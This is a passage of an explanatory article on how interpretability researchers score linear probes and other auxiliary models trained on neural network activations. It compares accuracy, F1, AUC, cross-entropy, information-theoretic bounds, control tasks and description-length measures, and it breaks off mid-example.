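# How to evaluate probes and other auxiliary models in interpretability

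## What auxiliary models are and how they are scored

An auxiliary model is a model that researchers train on the activations of another neural network, the numbers it computes internally. They use it to learn whether that network, called the studied network, keeps track of some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the part of speech of a word, and in which part of the network it does so. Researchers score each auxiliary model and usually treat a good score as evidence that the property is there, but there is no agreed principle for choosing the score or deciding how good it has to be.

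A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using weights set during training, and passes the result to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A language model splits text into tokens (words and pieces of words), and each layer produces one vector per token. Anyone with access to the network can record these vectors, but they are hard to interpret because a person can't tell what hundreds or thousands of numbers mean by looking at them.

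### Training one probe

The simplest auxiliary model is the linear probe. Bau Lab's tutorial *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* uses film review sentiment as an example, with a language model whose layer 8 produces vectors of 768 numbers. Suppose an investigator has a set of reviews, half labeled "positive" and half labeled "negative".

She first runs the network she is studying on every review and saves the activations at layer 8. Each token in a review has its own vector, so she has to pick one (commonly the last token's) or average them all. For "This movie was terrible" she stores the resulting 768 numbers and the label "negative".

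The studied network stays frozen throughout. Its weights do not change, so the probe cannot improve the activations it has to work with.

Then she fits the probe. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant, $s$ is the probe's raw score, and $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to "positive". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the probe does on the labelled reviews. For a concept with more than two values, the probe has one list of weights per value, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one.

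The last step is to test the probe on reviews that played no part in the fitting. The tutorial suggests using 80% of the data for training, 10% for deciding when to stop and 10% for the final test. The test is essential because this probe has 769 adjustable numbers, so barring coincidences in the data, it can fit any labels on up to 769 reviews, even labels assigned by coin toss.

If the probe classifies 90 of 100 new reviews correctly, $w$ is a direction in activation space that separates positive from negative reviews, and the investigator can say that sentiment is linearly accessible at layer 8. As the tutorial stresses, this does not show whether the network uses that direction. If the linear probe fails, she can try a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe, a small neural network that computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP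 probe can pick up patterns that no single direction captures, but it does not give her a direction that she can identify with sentiment.

### Other auxiliary models

A concept activation vector is the direction a linear probe finds when an investigator defines a concept by example. To find a vector for politeness, for instance, the investigator collects polite requests and random sentences, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the model's activations on the two sets, and keeps the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

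Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn to reconstruct each activation using a few features from a large set, and researchers then inspect the features to see which concepts, if any, they match.

A learned mask multiplies the output of each component of the studied network, such as a neuron or a whole layer, by a separate number $m$ between 0 and 1. Training lowers the sum of the network's loss on some task and a penalty $\lambda \sum m$, so most values of $m$ shrink. The task seems to need the components whose $m$ stays near 1.

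An alignment map links each variable of the algorithm that a network is hypothesized to carry out to a part of the network's activation space. To check the map, researchers swap the activations in that part between two inputs and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search is one example of this approach. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods for making probe directions more causally relevant.

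A verbaliser is a language model that takes in an activation and describes it, or answers questions about it, in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one method, LatentQA, that trains the verbaliser on triples of an activation, a question and the right answer.

### Losses and scores for labelled concepts

A loss is the quantity that training lowers, and a score is the quantity that the researcher reports. They can be the same, but often are not. The notation here follows *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a critical review of the method. The studied network is $f$, its activation at layer $l$ on input $x$ is $f_l(x)$, the probe is $g$, and the property that $g$ has to predict is $z$. The studied network learned from the original dataset, $D_O$, and the probe learns from another dataset, $D_P$.

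Cross-entropy is the standard loss for labels. If $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label of case $i$, then over $N$ cases

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i .$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If a probe assigns the correct label a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69 nats, and at 0.001 it is 6.9 nats.

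Where the concept is a quantity, such as a star rating from one to five, the usual loss is squared error, the average of $(z_i - \hat z_i)^2$, with $\hat z_i$ the probe's prediction. Its size depends on the units of $z$, so researchers often report R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average label. A perfect probe has an R-squared of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

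The pairwise logistic margin is a loss computed on pairs of cases, each with one positive case with raw score $s_p$ and one negative case with raw score $s_n$. It is the average of $-\ln \sigma(s_p - s_n)$ over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that turned $s$ into $p$ above. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69, which falls to 0.05 if the positive case scores 3 higher. The constant $b$ cancels in the subtraction, so a probe trained this way has no built-in threshold between "no" and "yes", and someone has to set one afterwards.

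The difference of means does not use a classification loss. The investigator subtracts the average activation of the negative cases from that of the positive cases: $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, sets the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference of means depends only on the two averages, while logistic regression (a linear probe with cross-entropy loss) learns from every case and can separate the groups better when the averages are a poor guide.

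A toy example shows that the difference of means can classify much less accurately than logistic regression. Suppose an activation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers. The first averages 4 higher in positive cases than in negative ones and has a standard deviation of 4 within each class. The second averages only 1 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means is $(4, 1)$, which puts most of its weight on the noisier first number and classifies about 70% of cases correctly. Logistic regression would put nearly all its weight on the second number and make almost no mistakes.

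Multiplying the difference of means $w$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix corrects for the spread within the classes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of how language models build up the directions that probes find, uses such a correction only to measure accuracy. It traces the raw difference instead, on the grounds that this direction is more causally involved in the network's outputs than the one from logistic regression. The reported accuracy is therefore for a different direction from the one whose mechanism the paper studies.

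Three further scores are common for yes-or-no concepts. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe picks the correct label. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases that it catches). It is their harmonic mean, which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

for $TP$ correct "yes" answers, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) takes its name from a plot of the share of positives caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher raw score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Only the order of the raw scores matters to it, so it needs no threshold.

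### Where the scores disagree

Take two probes for a concept that is present in half of the cases. Each is right on 9 cases in 10. One always gives its chosen label probability 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.999. Their accuracy is the same. Their cross-entropies are

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(0.9 \ln 0.999 + 0.1 \ln 0.001) \approx 0.69 .$$

Assigning probability 0.5 to each of the two labels also gives a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats. By that measure the second probe is no better than chance, because its one confident error in ten cancels its gains on the other nine cases.

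The two probes may even differ only in scale. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of 2.2 and a probability of 0.999 to one of 6.9, so multiplying the first probe's $w$ and $b$ by about 3.1 yields the second, with the same direction in activation space. The difference in cross-entropy seems to be an accident of the fitting if the goal is to find where the studied network represents the concept, but the overconfidence is a defect if the goal is to measure how much one can learn about the concept from the probabilities this probe outputs.

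Scores can also mislead when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in 5% of cases, a "probe" that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95%. Suppose that, over 1,000 cases, a second probe catches 45 of the 50 positives and raises 95 false alarms among the 950 negatives. It clearly detects something, yet its accuracy is only 90%. F1 ranks the two correctly, giving 0 to the constant "no" and 0.47 to the second probe, though 0.47 still looks low. Cross-entropy can mislead too. Always giving "yes" a probability of 0.05 yields a cross-entropy of only 0.20 nats, which would be excellent for a balanced concept, but here a probe can reach it without using its input.

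AUC and F1 also disagree on real probes. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for five formatting habits, including em dashes, tables and horizontal rules, on activations from layer 16 of a version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For em dashes, the difference of means had an AUC of 0.948 but an F1 of only 0.406. It ranked a token with the habit above a token without it about 95% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were poor. The problem was the direction, since a linear probe trained with token-by-token labels reached 1.0000 on both scores. For tables, the difference of means and a linear probe trained with the pairwise loss both had an AUC of 0.9457, but their F1 scores were 0.544 and 0.599 respectively.

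AUC and F1 can also rank two probes in opposite orders. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. On horizontal rules, it had a lower AUC than a linear probe trained on whole responses (0.9957 against 0.9971) but a higher F1 (0.870 against 0.765). The difference in AUC is small enough to be noise, but the difference in F1 is large enough that most people would choose the attention probe. Bhalla and colleagues set the thresholds on the same held-out examples they used for scoring, which inflates every F1 in the comparison.

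Probes with similar scores can also disagree about the concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of linear probe to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones: the difference of means, logistic regression, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Logistic regression and the support vector machine found practically the same direction. On a test set of 484 Reddit questions, the difference of means had nearly the same AUC as the other two, but the cosine between its direction and theirs was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees. When each probe picked out the fifth of the questions it scored as most rhetorical, the overlap was about 0.25 (shared items divided by all items on either list), which means that two lists shared roughly two in five of their entries. The two directions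 therefore lead to different answers about which questions the network treats as most rhetorical, and the AUC is no basis for choosing between them.

### Why no standard follows from the set-up

Belinkov writes the result of a probing experiment as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$, which shows that it depends on the probe $g$ and both datasets, $D_O$ and $D_P$, as well as on the studied network $f$. He asks whether a result of 87.8 would be high or low, which can't be determined from these four inputs alone.

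The investigator chooses most of what goes into a probe's score. She chooses the concept and defines it with a rule that assigns labels to inputs. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can therefore find only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to collect good data. She also chooses the data, which determines how rare the concept is and what else varies with it. Finally, she chooses the form of the probe and the loss. Any of these choices can change the score by ten points even when the studied network is unchanged.

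Choices of this kind arise throughout machine learning, but they do less harm outside interpretability. The maker of a spam filter also picks data, a model and a loss, but her labels record whether each message is spam, which is what the filter is meant to detect. The scores above measure how well a probe matches the investigator's labels, but she wants to know whether the studied network represents sentiment, and nobody observes the answer. A high score can come from another property that tends to accompany sentiment. A low score, as Barez and colleagues note, can mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it.

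Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a general tool and tried them on image classifiers, with one probe per layer. They considered reporting training loss, validation loss, or classification error, which is one minus the accuracy. They thought validation loss was more meaningful than training loss, though not always easy to track. For many of their experiments they instead reported classification error, because it is "ultimately often the quantity that matters the most". They noted that they could also have used top-five error. They also thought researchers need not worry much about how close a probe is to its optimum, as long as the measurements improve their understanding of the model.

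That relaxed attitude suited their case because their probes predicted the same classes as the network, so the probes' error could be compared with the network's own. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' validation error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block measured. The finding was the trend across layers, so no single value had to reach a particular threshold. A language model trained to predict the next token, by contrast, has no sentiment error of its own to compare with a sentiment probe's.

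One of their side results shows that high probe accuracy alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything. They placed probes in an untrained network and tested them on handwritten digits. Passing the images through the network's random layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. But a thermometer's scale is set by the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water, and probes have no such reference points. Ten years later, Barez and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating interpretability methods. One limitation they list is that its thresholds, such as the accuracy that counts as success, "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need to be calibrated by experiment.

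Researchers have proposed five standards for scoring auxiliary models. The first uses the strongest available probe, on the grounds that a weaker one can only understate the information in an activation. The second counts a concept as found only if it is easy to read out, with a simple probe or a short description. The third, which is more recent, places each score between a floor, the best that simple inputs can achieve, and a ceiling, the best that the whole input allows. The fourth, used by researchers interested in mechanism, requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activation that alters the studied network's output in the expected way. The fifth selects the auxiliary model that performs best on a practical task, such as catching harmful outputs.

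## The view that the strongest probe gives the truest score

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued for using the probe that performs best, however complex it is. The paper defined probing as measuring how much information an activation carries about a concept. Under that definition, the best-performing probe always gives the best estimate. The accepted view at the time was that a probe should be simple, because a powerful one might learn the concept from its training labels instead of finding it in the activations.

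### From cross-entropy to information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a label before seeing any evidence. If $T$ is the label and $p(t)$ is the share of cases in which it has the value $t$, then

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats. A label that is positive in half the cases has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is positive in 5% of cases, the entropy is 0.29 bits, and if it never varies, the entropy is 0.

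The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows the activation $R$. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

It is zero if the activation and the label are independent, and it equals $H(T)$ if the activation settles the label completely.

An investigator can't compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true probability $p(t \mid r)$ of each label given each activation, and she has only a sample of labelled cases. What she does have is a probe, which assigns probabilities $q(t \mid r)$ of its own. Since $-\log q = -\log p + \log (p/q)$, averaging over cases splits the probe's cross-entropy into two parts:

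$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(p/q)$. It measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy therefore can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$, which gives the bound

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

The two probes from the previous section were each right on 9 cases in 10. Their concept was balanced, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit. The probe that gave its chosen label probability 0.9 had a cross-entropy of 0.33 nats, or 0.47 bits, so the activation holds at least 0.53 bits about the concept. The overconfident probe had a cross-entropy of just under 1 bit, so its lower bound for the same activation is about 0.00 bits, which is also true but uninformative.

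If the investigator measures cross-entropy on new cases, no probe can overstate the information, apart from sampling error. She can therefore try a stronger probe and keep the highest lower bound without making her estimate worse.

Subtracting the cross-entropy from the label entropy also keeps a probe from looking good just because the concept is rare. If the concept is present in 5% of examples, a probe that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 has a low cross-entropy of 0.20 nats. The label entropy is also 0.20 nats, so the bound is zero.

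In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the activations encode the concept or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues used the bound to answer this question, which they called a false dichotomy. On new cases, a probe can do better than predicting from the label frequencies only by using information about the label in the activation, and their definition of encoding a concept requires only that the activation contain such information.

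### Why every layer gets the same score

The difficulty, which Pimentel and colleagues raised themselves, comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about anything outside it. Suppose a probe predicts sentiment from layer 8. Anyone who has the text can run the network up to layer 8 and apply the same probe, so any prediction that can be made from the layer can also be made from the text. If $S$ is the text, then $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If the exact text could in principle be worked out from the activation, the same argument applies in reverse and the two quantities are equal.

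Pimentel and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activation. They considered this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. If it holds, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. They wrote that, under their own definition, searching for syntax in those activations is "nonsensical".

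Later work supports the assumption for a different kind of network, the decoder-only transformer, which is the design behind most current text generators. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with ordinary random initialisation and training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same last-token activation. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small, without error and in 28 seconds on average. They concluded that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. That holds only for concepts that can be determined from the prompt.

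Encryption shows a problem with this standard. Suppose someone encrypts every film review with the same secret key. The encrypted reviews carry exactly as much information about sentiment as the originals, because the key reverses the encryption, and an ideal probe would have the key built in. But nobody would say that the encryption represents sentiment, and a probe trained on a few thousand encrypted reviews would do no better than chance. Mutual information with sentiment is the same for the encrypted text, the plain text and a layer in which a plane separates positive from negative reviews.

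*Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) proves a formal version of this. It constructs a reversible recoding, which loses no information, but any reader limited to a fixed number of look-ups into the code is wrong half the time about each stored item. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar point about recovering a prompt from its activations, which has a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

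### The gain over a control function

Pimentel and colleagues' reply was to measure information relative to a baseline. A control function $c$ deliberately discards part of the activation. Theirs discards context: it identifies the word that the activation belongs to and substitutes a fixed vector for that word, so "love" gets the same vector in "love is blind" and in "they love films". The gain is the information lost in the substitution:

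$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

This does not restore a comparison between layers. If two layers both lose nothing, $I(T;R)$ equals $I(T;S)$ at each of them. The control keeps only the word, $W$, whichever layer it starts from. Assuming the word vectors are all distinct, the gain at both layers is

$$G = I(T;S) - I(T;W) = I(T;S \mid W),$$

which is the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word. It is a fact about the language, and the layer does not appear in it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this, writing that "a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

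Measured gains do differ between layers, because real probes are imperfect. An investigator estimates the gain as the difference between two cross-entropies, each of which includes its own KL term:

$$\hat G = G - \mathrm{KL}_{R} + \mathrm{KL}_{c}.$$

With the same control for both layers, $G$ and $\mathrm{KL}_c$ cancel, leaving

$$\hat G_{8} - \hat G_{3} = \mathrm{KL}_{3} - \mathrm{KL}_{8}.$$

If layer 8 shows 0.2 bits more gain than layer 3, the whole 0.2 bits is probe error. The investigator's probes came closer to the ideal at layer 8. This difference reflects how easy the concept is to extract, which may well be what she wanted to know, but under this standard it is an error that a better probe would remove.

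Probe error can also produce a gain when the added input carries no new information. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) describes a case where a probe's second input is computed entirely from its first. Adding the second input still improves the best logistic probe by about 0.0257 nats, because a logistic probe cannot do that computation itself.

### Results in eleven languages

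Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 multi-layer probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and reported its cross-entropy on test data. Their controls were fastText word vectors, which are trained on large amounts of text, and one-hot vectors, which are arbitrary codes that the probe has to learn from scratch.

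The first concept was part of speech. These are five of the languages, with all figures in bits:

| Language | Entropy of labels | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Cross-entropy, one-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
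| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the label entropy. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative, though only barely in Telugu. A true gain can't be negative, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of fitting the probes with limited training data.

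The vectors in both controls identify the word and nothing else, so the true gain over each control is the same. But the estimated gains in Turkish are −0.13 and 0.52 bits. The 0.65-bit difference is all probe error, and it is more than twice the largest gain over fastText in any language.

Even the positive gains are doubtful. The rest of the sentence can't add more information than the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that uncertainty at 0.14 bits for Korean, about half of BERT's supposed gain of 0.27 bits. They warned that their method underestimates it, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, much of the Korean gain probably comes from a badly fitted fastText probe.

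The second concept, the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on (such as subject or object), relies more on context. Here the gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages, from 1.2% of the label entropy in Turkish to 12.2% in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT did not seem to encode much more syntax than a simple baseline, and that part of speech is a poor test because most words have only one likely tag. The second conclusion is safer because it is about the languages. BERT is long out of date, and the figures are now useful mainly as evidence about the measure.

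### How far the gain agrees with control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's own remedy was the control task, in which the same kind of probe has to predict random labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the question that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. They rearranged the identity behind the bound:

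$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

A low cross-entropy can come from either of two distinct causes, an activation rich in information or a probe that fits the task well. Both sides accept the algebra. As Pimentel and colleagues said, $I(T;R)$ does not change for one fixed activation, so a better probe only tightens the bound on it. But when an investigator compares two activations, she can't tell whether a difference in cross-entropy comes from the information in the activations or from how well the probes fit.

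Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that when selectivity is computed from cross-entropy instead of accuracy, its error has the same form as the gain's error: the KL term of the real probe minus that of the control probe, plus a constant. They expected selectivity and gain to rank probes alike, and tested this on part-of-speech probes for multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 combinations of settings.

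Zhu and Rudzicz reported that the two criteria "highly agree", but their numbers don't support this. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They called this on par with two "very strong baselines", the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, but those were just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring one criterion in accuracy and the other in cross-entropy. The derivation uses cross-entropy for both, and they did not report the correlation for that pair.

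Both criteria did lead to the same broad advice, such as not stopping training too early. On BERT's activations, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better on both criteria than larger probes or linear ones. The strongest probe is the one that best predicts new cases, and with limited data it is often not the biggest.

### Questions the bound can answer

Pimentel and Cotterell, who had helped propose the standard, soon revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They wrote that a complex probe with unlimited data would estimate the information in the sentence, which is not a meaningful guide to the activations. They proposed measuring how much a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so a layer can score higher than the text it came from. In English,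 random word vectors scored far below fastText with few examples and almost as high with many, as one would expect if both contain the same information but it is easier to learn from fastText. Usable information also measures ease of extraction, but it limits the family of probes instead of the data.

When the question is how much information an activation contains, the original bound still determines which of two probes to trust on that same activation. It can also prove that information is present. Suppose a company stores activations and wants to know whether they reveal its users' illnesses. If any probe, however elaborate, achieves a clearly positive bound on new users, the activations reveal this information. A bound of zero would not prove the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

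Some parts of a network do lose information, and the bound can be informative there. In a decoder-only model, the activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens, so it holds nothing about the sixth beyond what those five predict. A single neuron or a single direction also discards most of an activation. But two lower bounds can't establish which of two places holds more information, since the place with the lower bound may just have the worse probe. The comparison also needs an upper limit. By the data-processing inequality, an activation can't hold more information about a property of the input than the whole input does, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this limit into a ceiling that investigators can estimate.

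## The view that a concept must be easy to read out

A probe with the decryption key built in could read the sentiment of an encrypted film review. Researchers who limit how much computation a probe can do accept that the encrypted text contains the sentiment, but they attribute the result to the probe because it did the decrypting. They count a concept as found only if a probe that does very little computation can read it out.

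In an image classifier, for example, the input pixels already contain enough information to determine whether a photograph shows a dog. A powerful enough probe can learn to recognise dogs from the pixels alone, so its success is not evidence about the network. But if a linear probe fails on the pixels and succeeds at the tenth layer, the layers in between must have done most of the computation needed to recognise dogs. This inference is weaker for more powerful probes, because they can do more of that computation themselves.

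The difficulty is to measure how much work a probe does.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on labels that no language model could have learned beforehand. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags.

The control task assigns each distinct word, or word type, a random tag, drawn using the frequencies of the real tags. The word keeps that tag in every sentence, even if "dog" is tagged as a past-tense verb. If $C(v)$ is the tag for word type $v$, the labels of a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are $C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)$. No rule connects one word's tag to another's, so a probe has to recognise each word from its activation and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data.

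These are the accuracies on ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, in percent, with the selectivity (real tags minus random tags) in the last column:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

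Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Shrinking that layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled the selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, slightly lowered the larger probe's selectivity, to 4.1. The linear probes also put the right random tag on about two thirds of the words, so even a linear probe can memorise a good deal.

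Selectivity is harder to use when the more accurate probe is also the less selective one. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word type always followed one of three rules: it attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. The definition of selectivity doesn't determine whether 3.3 points of accuracy are worth 7.3 points of selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some syntactic information, and that an investigator may reasonably choose the probe with a hidden layer to extract it.

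They also used selectivity to compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Their explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can use it to guess the tag. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had.

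### What random labels miss

How easily a probe learns a control task depends on the activation, because the probe has to recognise each word before it can recall the word's random tag. Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but their own comparison of layers relies on this dependence.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, made the dependence visible with a method that uses no separate classifier. They gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by one of its words, and read the tag off the model's prediction for the next token. GPT-2 stayed frozen. The only trained part was a prefix of 200 artificial tokens at the start of the input. They ran the same test, along with two ordinary probes, on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. All figures are accuracies in percent:

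| Method | Trained network, real tags | Trained network, random tags | Random network, real tags | Random network, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained network (19.80, against 24.43 and 40.81). But it looks like the best on the random network, because its accuracy on the real tags is barely above the 12.58% achieved by always guessing the most common tag. Accuracy on random tags was also lower on the random network than on the trained one, by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the multilayer probe and 13 for the linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activation, and subtracting it penalises an activation for making words easy to recognise.

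The case for prompting itself is weaker. The prefix acts inside the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that a random network's noise may stop the prefix from learning anything. If so, prompting's low score on a random network shows that it needs a working network, and is poor evidence that it learns little by itself.

Control tasks also don't measure what a probe can do with the words around a token, because each random tag depends on only one word. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that this limitation matters by training small probes to identify a nearby word, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, from BERT's activation for one token. The probes got the next word right up to 62.3% of the time, the previous word 51.2%, words two places away 24.2% and words three places away 14.7%. From BERT's lowest layer, where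 the vectors don't yet include information from surrounding words, the figures were between 6% and 12%.

A single activation thus carries approximate information about the neighbouring words, and a probe could use it to compute the grammar itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identities of those words. They argue that researchers should rule this out before claiming to have found linguistic structure, and that none of the usual baselines does so. Random labels and random word vectors test memorisation, and plain word embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words. A network with random upper layers does mix in that information, but it may preserve it less well than a trained network.

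### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the probe's work directly, in bits. Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

If Alice and Bob had the same probe, Alice could send each label using $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. Labels with a probability near 1 would take almost no bits. The length of the whole message would be the probe's average cross-entropy in bits times the number of labels. But Bob does not have the probe, which was trained on the labels he is waiting to receive, so a fair count must also include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

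The online code does this without ever sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its training procedure, its random seed and a series of cut points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ in the list of $n$ labels.
2. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both now train a probe on those $t_1$ labels. Because they follow the same procedure, they end up with identical copies.
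4. Alice encodes the labels up to $t_2$ with her copy, and Bob decodes them with his.
5. Both train a new probe on all $t_2$ labels, use it for the next block, and continue until Bob has everything.

The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ are the activations, $y$ the labels and $\theta_i$ the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the early blocks expensive.

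Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, and two layers on which the probe ends up equally good but learns at different speeds:

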